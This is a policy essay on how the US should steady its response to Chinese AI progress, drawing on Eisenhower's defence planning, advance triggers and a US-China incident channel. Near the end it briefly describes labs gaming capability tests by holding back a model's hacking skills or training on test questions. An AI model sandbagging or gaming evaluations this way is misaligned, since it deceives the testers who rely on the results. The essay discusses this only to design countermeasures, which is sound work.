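To show how the method works, the table scores chip controls, protection of model weights against theft, and funding to help businesses and public services adopt AI. China is racing in all four worlds, so only the first two questions vary. A score of 3 means a policy is very valuable after its costs, 0 means it achieves nothing on balance, and −1 means it does some harm. The scores are rough judgements based on Sullivan and Feldman's descriptions. The two averages use invented probabilities. The first gives Worlds Five and Seven a 35% chance each and the other two 15% each, and the second swaps these figures.

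| Policy | World One | World Three | World Five | World Seven | Average if AI probably levels off | Average if superintelligence is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Security for model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| Funding for adoption | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.40 | 1.60 |

Funding adoption and securing model weights both remain worth pursuing even if a forecast is wrong. Funding adoption helps in every world. Securing weights never does harm, though it achieves little in World Seven, where rivals can reproduce a model without stealing it.

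The value of chip controls depends mainly on whether catching up is hard. They score an average of 2.5 in the two worlds where catching up is hard (One and Five) and 0 in the two where it is easy. In World Seven, China gets around the controls, and they may slow the spread of American systems abroad. Even so, if the other three worlds are equally likely, chip controls do more good than harm unless the chance of World Seven is greater than two-thirds.

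Reversibility matters too. The government can cut funding for adoption in the next budget, but nobody can recover stolen weights. Washington can lift chip controls in a day, though China's effort to replace American chips would continue.

### How 2026 changed the odds

Sullivan and Feldman's essay came out before the acceleration that alarmed Amodei. Since then, AI systems have taken on much more of the work of building their successors, and Alberto cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, as a sign of how fast frontier AI is advancing. A long plateau is now less likely than it seemed in January, so Worlds One to Four should get more weight. This shifts the results towards the last column of the table, where the three policies score almost the same and adoption no longer stands out. Chip controls gain the most from the shift, but security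 for weights scores highest by a small margin.

The evidence on whether China can catch up is mixed. K3 got within about three months of the frontier, but Chinese companies seem to rely heavily on American models and chips, and both are becoming harder for them to get. China's aims are also unclear, since some of its companies are chasing the frontier while the government focuses on applications.

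These odds are a better basis for chip policy than the latest headlines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both parties in Congress are now trying to tighten chip controls through the year-end defence bill. But the push followed the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, which may be a good reason to enforce the controls better but is not evidence about how quickly China can catch up.

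Sullivan and Feldman wrote that if superintelligence came within reach, their first question would no longer be worth asking, and the question of whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous might replace it. The three policies in the table do little about a dangerous superintelligence except protect it from theft. Slower development and an agreement with China would do more, and both are easier to arrange before anyone has built a superintelligence.

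## Rules and institutions that keep responses in proportion

A government that has settled its goals for AI still has to keep to them through surprises and elections. The most thorough attempt to hold goals steady during a technological rivalry began in 1953, when Dwight Eisenhower became president in the middle of the Korean War and a nuclear arms race.

### Eisenhower's long haul

According to federal budget tables, American defence spending fell from $83 billion in fiscal year 1945 to $9 billion in 1948, then climbed to $53 billion in 1953. President Truman's planners had also been preparing for 1954, the year by which they expected the Soviet Union to have enough atomic bombs for a crippling surprise attack. Eisenhower disliked both the swings in spending and the deadline. Before he took office, he told his advisers that he wanted a defence the country could sustain "for the long haul",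 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The "New Look"*.

Eisenhower explained his approach to defence spending in *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security* (1953). He argued that nobody could know when the danger would peak, so the country needed a defence it could sustain indefinitely. Blind responses to "fire-alarm emergencies" would waste money, because people who mobilise in a rush ignore cost and order. He also believed that Soviet leaders hoped to ruin the American economy by frightening the country into overspending. Complete security would require total mobilisation, with the government directing workers and controlling prices, and Americans would lose the freedom they were trying to defend. He warned against "magic numbers" of ships, divisions or dollars. He instead listed what was vital, removed duplication and then added up the cost, which let him cut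 Truman's request for new money by about $8.5 billion.

Eisenhower also rebuilt the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. *A New Look for National Security* describes a planning board of officials from the main departments, which met three times a week to draft policies. The board wrote disagreements into the drafts as "splits" for the president to settle, instead of smoothing them over. In the summer of 1953, three teams spent more than five weeks developing rival strategies in an exercise called Operation Solarium. George Kennan's team defended containment, another proposed threatening general war if the Soviets crossed a fixed line, and the third wanted to push communism back. Eisenhower kept containment but relied more on nuclear weapons.

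From fiscal year 1955 through 1961, defence spending stayed between $42.5 billion and $49.6 billion and fell as a share of the economy. The policy was cheap partly because nuclear weapons cost less than armies. Maxwell Taylor, Eisenhower's former army chief of staff, complained in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960) that it left the country to choose between nuclear war and retreat if an enemy attacked somewhere minor.

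### The Gaither report

A month after Sputnik, a panel of outside experts chaired by H. Rowan Gaither warned Eisenhower that the Soviets could destroy American bombers on the ground, that an attack might kill or injure half the population, and that by 1959 the bombers would be highly vulnerable to ICBMs. The panel recommended spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. The Pentagon's annual budget was then about $38 billion.

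When Eisenhower met the panel on 4 November 1957, he said that American forces were stronger than it had indicated and that the critical period was about five years away. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) shows that he worried mostly about support at home. Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, he said, but it was very hard to get them to accept an indefinite one. Someone had advised him to call for a short spurt of effort instead of admitting that the problem might last forty years. He refused because he thought that was inaccurate. The Soviet Union lasted another thirty-four years. Earlier in 1957, before Sputnik, Congress had cut his $38 billion defence request to less than $36 billion.

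Three days later he told the National Security Council that it was essential that "we neither become panicked nor allow ourselves to be complacent", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). The council did not decide on the recommendations that day. It assigned each one to a department for comment by 15 December and asked the defence secretary how much of the programme could go into the next budget.

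The five-week delay let officials consider the panel's proposals separately. Eisenhower already favoured spreading out the bombers, and in January he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion more, partly for that and for missiles. He put shelters low on the list, although one panel member reckoned they would cost only about $100 per life they might save. Eisenhower doubted the nation could survive as an organised society after losing half its cities and industry. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought European allies without shelters would desert an America that had them.

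Dispersing American bombers was a proportionate response even to the frightening forecasts of 1957. It made them harder to destroy whether the Soviets attacked with missiles or bombers, and Eisenhower could expand the programme if the threat grew.

### What steadiness cost, and whether it lasted

On the day he received the report, Eisenhower wondered aloud how long it would stay secret. The Washington Post published its main findings on 20 December, and Democrats demanded the full text, which he refused to release. In the November 1958 elections the Republicans lost 48 House seats, though a recession probably hurt them more than Sputnik did. In 1960, at a press conference described in TIME's *The Presidency Crossfire*, he told reporters that he wanted only a strong and safe country and was "obviously running for nothing".

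Eisenhower could risk being unpopular because the Constitution barred him from a third term, but Richard Nixon, his vice president, was running for president and could not take that risk. In July 1960 Nixon and Nelson Rockefeller, a Republican rival, agreed in a joint statement that there must be "no price ceiling on America's security". Both parties were now promising to spend more on defense.

Defense spending stayed fairly steady after Kennedy's election. It rose by about 10% between 1961 and 1964, with much of the increase going to the missiles he had campaigned for, then fell back to $50.6 billion in 1965 before the Vietnam War drove it up. Kennedy did not keep the institutions, though. He dissolved the planning board within weeks of taking office because he preferred to work with a few close advisers. One president's habits therefore seem a weak protection against swings between complacency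 and panic, and rules that a successor has to repeal openly might last longer.

### Measuring the rival on a schedule

Better measurement can correct poor estimates. The best evidence is from satellites, which helped lower the forecast of Soviet missiles within months. Analysts also have to compare the two sides, because Eisenhower could not tell from a count of Soviet missiles whether American bombers would survive them.

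In 1973 the Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment to compare how opposing forces would perform against each other, including their weaknesses and where the trends were leading. Andrew Marshall, an economist, ran it until 2015. Admirers credit him with seeing earlier than the CIA how heavily military spending burdened the Soviet economy. Most of the office's studies remain secret, so outsiders cannot judge their accuracy. The office did not prevent the scare over the window of vulnerability, though other agencies were responsible for estimating missile accuracy. In March 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

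For AI, the closest equivalent is CAISI's testing of Chinese models. Soon after R1 came out, CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* recommended that the government invest in evaluation, mainly to find bias, and take a long-term view instead of retaliating. CAISI's tests would be more useful if it ran them on a fixed schedule, gave American and Chinese models the same private questions, and published a range instead of a single number. It could then score its estimates against later evidence and give the officials who read them the brief training that improved judgements in Friedman's study.

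An assessor also needs some independence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also licenses chip exports, so a finding that China had nearly caught up could embarrass the department's leadership. Outside assessors are not always more accurate, since Team B moved the estimates of Soviet missile accuracy further from the truth. Joint tests with another government, like the one CAISI and its British counterpart ran on Kimi K3, make it harder for either government to slant the results.

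Some of the best evidence for using independent estimates comes from public finance. Chile's government earns a lot from copper, whose price swings widely. Since the early 2000s, its budget rule has tied spending to independent expert panels' estimates of the long-run copper price and the economy's long-run trend. The economist Jeffrey Frankel found in 2011 that official budget forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, especially during booms, while Chile's were not. The government saved heavily when copper prices were high and spent the savings in the 2009 recession. Presidents of different parties kept the rule, although they loosened its targets. A panel assessing a rival state would face a problem that Chile's panels do not, because the rival might try to deceive it.

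### Triggers agreed in advance

Alarm and lobbying have most influence when officials must decide what the evidence means and what to do about it in the same week. They can settle part of the second question beforehand. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of work for the US Air Force, developed a method for this in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), which they wrote for the Army. It has five steps, which are easiest to follow with an example from chip policy:

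1. List the assumptions behind a plan, such as "Chinese companies need American chips to train frontier models".
2. Pick out those that could fail and would bring the plan down if they did.
3. Choose signposts, meaning events that would show an assumption failing. One would be a Chinese model near the frontier that its developer had trained entirely on Chinese chips.
4. Take shaping actions to keep the assumption true, such as stopping chip smuggling.
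5. Take hedging actions in case it fails anyway, such as strengthening cyber defences.

In a 2001 article on adaptive policies, Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave added triggers to signposts, the indicators that planners monitor. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which the government takes a specified action. Flood planners have taken this approach furthest. Britain's Environment Agency adopted a plan for the Thames estuary in 2012 that tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood walls, and sets out which defences to build as they change. After the plan's first full review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. The case shows that a government can run such a plan for a decade and use it to increase its effort.

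The naval scare of 1909 is a harder test than the Thames because it involved people who could lobby and bluff. The British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up battleship construction. The cabinet compromised by ordering four ships and asking Parliament for the power to begin four more if needed. Crowds chanted "We want eight and we won't wait", and in July the government announced that it would build all eight, citing mainly new Austrian and Italian plans. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the extra ships, wrote in *The World Crisis* that the Admiralty's forecast for 1912 proved wrong. He added that he had been right only in a narrow sense, because war came in 1914.

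The 1909 trigger failed because nobody had defined "necessary". A useful trigger specifies the indicator, the threshold, the person who certifies that it has been met and the measures it then permits. It should also rule out some measures until then, or officials will treat the trigger as a minimum rather than a limit. There is no good evidence yet that governments can keep to such triggers when they face a rival during a public scare.

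### Reversible measures first

Early evidence is usually the least reliable, so it makes sense for a government to begin with measures it can undo. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy considered bombing the missile sites but first ordered a naval blockade to stop further deliveries of weapons. He could tighten or lift the blockade as Moscow responded, but he could not have undone an air strike. The Soviets removed the missiles. This is only one success, and luck contributed to it, but starting with the blockade gave both sides time to think.

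A measure may have permanent effects even if a government can legally cancel it. Chip controls, for example, have such effects if they speed up the development of China's chip industry. Officials should therefore ask what a rival will have done by the time they change their minds. Delay can also have permanent effects, for instance if a company releases a model's weights before the government acts.

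Temporary measures also tend to become permanent. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 permanent. Expiry dates can still help by giving opponents a fixed occasion to be heard. In 2015 the approaching deadline for one of the remaining powers helped reformers end the government's bulk collection of telephone records.

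### Steady money and regular reviews

Germany uses a long-term agreement to limit surges and cuts in research funding. Since 2006, the federal and state governments have promised their large research organisations a fixed annual increase, usually 3% and for some years 5%. The arrangement has lasted through a financial crisis and several changes of chancellor, and the current agreement runs until 2030. Organisations such as the Max Planck Society can therefore hire people without guessing their next budget. The promise is more politically than legally binding, so a country with less consensus about science might break it.

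The US Congress can make long-term funding more secure by appropriating several years' money in the original law, as it did for chip factories in 2022. A later Congress could take the money back, but it would have to vote to do so, rather than just fail to provide it. However, the government may keep paying for a mistake. It can limit that risk by guaranteeing a modest base for research, testing and training, and holding a separate reserve that it releases only when a trigger is met.

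Multi-year funding does not prevent scares. In the Naval Defence Act of 1889, the British Parliament approved £21.5 million for warships over five years and adopted the aim of matching the next two largest navies combined. By 1893 Britain was in another naval scare because France and Russia had kept building warships.

Regular reviews counter lapses of attention by making leaders examine the subject when no event forces them to. But they easily become rituals. The Pentagon held a review roughly every four years from 1997 to 2014, and Congress replaced it after critics complained that it mostly justified existing programmes. Project Solarium was a better model because each team had to make the best case for a different policy. An AI review could have one team argue for doing more and another for doing less, regardless of the latest headlines. It should also take place after a quiet year, when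 officials who feel safely ahead are most likely to cancel it.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

All these remedies work inside one government. But some dangerous mistakes are about what the other government is doing, and asking it may be the quickest way to correct them.

The first US-China talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan said they naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring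 of 2026.

On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and left chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). At their Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

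China's commerce ministry said the first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who both handle economic policy, lead the dialogue. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior attention and a regular calendar, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and keeping chips out of a trade negotiation will be difficult.

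Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he announced after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI must remain under human control. Neither government has explained which operations count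 as major or how anyone would check compliance.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither side seems to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The US and Chinese governments have not yet said what counts as an incident for the channel or who would answer a call, as an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country first needs a rule requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need technical staff to handle the reports and a common threshold for telling each other. Triolo thought a likely threshold was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without permission.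 Kyle Chan expected a higher one, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

### What a call can and cannot correct

The channel would be most useful for telling an accident from an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government. The older hotline between Washington and Moscow helped with a similar problem in June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviets that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate.

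A crisis hotline does no good if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking". Routine reports of small incidents could help create one.

A denial without evidence should change officials' estimates very little. Suppose American officials think there is a 40% chance that an intrusion by Chinese AI agents was deliberate. China would certainly deny responsibility if it was an accident, and would do so 90% of the time if it was an attack. A denial should lower the estimate only to about 38%. Now suppose China also provides computer logs and shuts the agents down while the Americans watch, and that it would do all of this 80% of the time after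 an accident but only 10% of the time after an attack. The estimate falls to about 8%. The governments therefore need to agree beforehand on what evidence they will exchange, which is awkward because the logs could reveal how a company's best model works.

The channel could also correct rumours, such as a false report that a laboratory had lost control of a model. It could do little about the misperceptions behind most of the swings in AI policy. Neither government will tell the other how good its unreleased models are or how much compute it has, and neither could trust the other's answer. Khrushchev had a direct interest in exaggerating his missile force, and he could have done so by telephone too. A call also cannot establish what a rival intends to do with its power in ten years. If the dialogue led the two countries to use some of the same tests, each would learn a little more about the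 other's released models, but each would still need its own testers to measure them.

### A plan for the first ninety days

Officials can combine these remedies in a plan written before the next surprise. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model near the frontier. The thresholds below are invented, and a real government would have to base its own on test data and its tolerance for risk.

| Day | Indicator | Threshold | Permitted measures | Expiry |
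|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's scores and early outside tests | Less than six months behind the best American model | Start government tests; warn hospitals, banks and power companies; keep the model off official devices | Day 10, unless renewed |
| 10 | Government hacking tests | Completes a standard attack on a simulated company network at least once in ten attempts | Emergency money to secure weakly defended networks | Day 90 |
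| 10 | Evidence of theft | A reviewer outside the accusing company and agency finds it convincing | Suspend the developer's access to American models and cloud services | Day 90 |
| 90 | Two rounds of tests on private questions | Less than three months behind in both | Propose lasting changes to chip rules; release the research reserve | Annual review |
| 90 | The same tests | More than six months behind in both | End the temporary measures but keep base funding for research and testing | Annual review |

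As the evidence improves, officials may take measures that are more costly and harder to undo. If something irreversible is about to happen, such as the release of a model's weights, they run the day-ten tests earlier. When the lag is between three and six months, they let temporary measures expire unless someone gives written reasons to renew them.

Requiring two rounds of tests to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose a single round wrongly puts the gap below three months 20% of the time and correctly detects such a gap 90% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, this requirement cuts false alarms to 4% and detection to 81%. The requirement makes sense for chip rules, which officials would find hard to undo, but not for a warning to hospitals. In practice, the two rounds share some errors, so false alarms would fall by less.

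Kimi K3 would have met the threshold for the first row on the day of its release. In the joint British and American test on day eight, K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, and that result would have released money for weakly defended networks. Officials would have had to show a reviewer their evidence of distillation before threatening sanctions. K3 was roughly three months behind at its release, so the case for new chip rules would have been borderline in mid-October, and the second round of tests would have decided it.

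A plan that starts only when a rival releases something does nothing to prevent complacency before then. The government should rehearse the plan once a year with an imaginary release, to check whether the testers have enough staff and the emergency money is still available.

### Speed, gaming and freedom to act

Critics can reasonably doubt that any review will keep up with AI, given that American export controls in the 1990s did not keep up with computers. By 1999 the controls covered ordinary office machines, and Apple advertised a desktop computer as a weapon because it was fast enough to be restricted. President Clinton had already announced a higher limit that summer, but a law required him to wait six months before raising it.

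The plan avoids part of this problem because its timetable starts with a release, and because most of its thresholds measure distance from the best American model, so they keep up as the technology advances. Officials can also take the first steps without a meeting. As the delay model suggested, acting sooner lets a government respond firmly with less risk of overshooting. Ninety days may still be too long, because American models sometimes make several months' worth of progress in less time, as Anthropic's did with Fable 5.2. If jumps like that become normal, the final stage should come after thirty days, with more of the decisions delegated. If AI could transform the balance of power within a few weeks, no review would be fast enough, and the government would have to rely on defences it had already built.

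A rival can also adjust its products or test results to a published threshold. After Washington set limits on chip performance in 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below them. A Chinese laboratory could hold back a model's hacking skills during tests or keep its best model private. A laboratory that wanted to look stronger could train its model on the test questions. To limit this, the government can vary the tests and publish the indicators and procedures while keeping the questions and exact cut-offs secret. Secrecy would also let officials quietly change a threshold after seeing the result, but depositing the cut-offs with a congressional committee in advance would make that harder. These measures don't help with a model that a rival never releases, so intelligence agencies would need their own triggers, such as the construction of an unusually large data centre.

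Leaders may object most strongly to losing their freedom of action. A president may want to trade chip controls for concessions, or to keep Beijing unsure how Washington will respond. The plan will also sometimes be wrong, and Eisenhower's distrust of magic numbers is a good reason not to obey thresholds mechanically. British monetary policy offers a useful compromise, which leaves the governor of the Bank of England the power to decide but requires a public explanation. When inflation misses its target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and saying what the Bank will do.

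A president could similarly override the AI plan by giving Congress written reasons, in secret if necessary. The override would lapse after thirty days unless renewed. No law can make a determined president take the explanation seriously, but the plan would also help a president resist pressure to do more. Eisenhower had to ask the public to trust his judgement because he could not reveal what his spy planes had found. A president who had published the indicators before a scare could point to them when critics demanded more, and could more easily wait for the tests.
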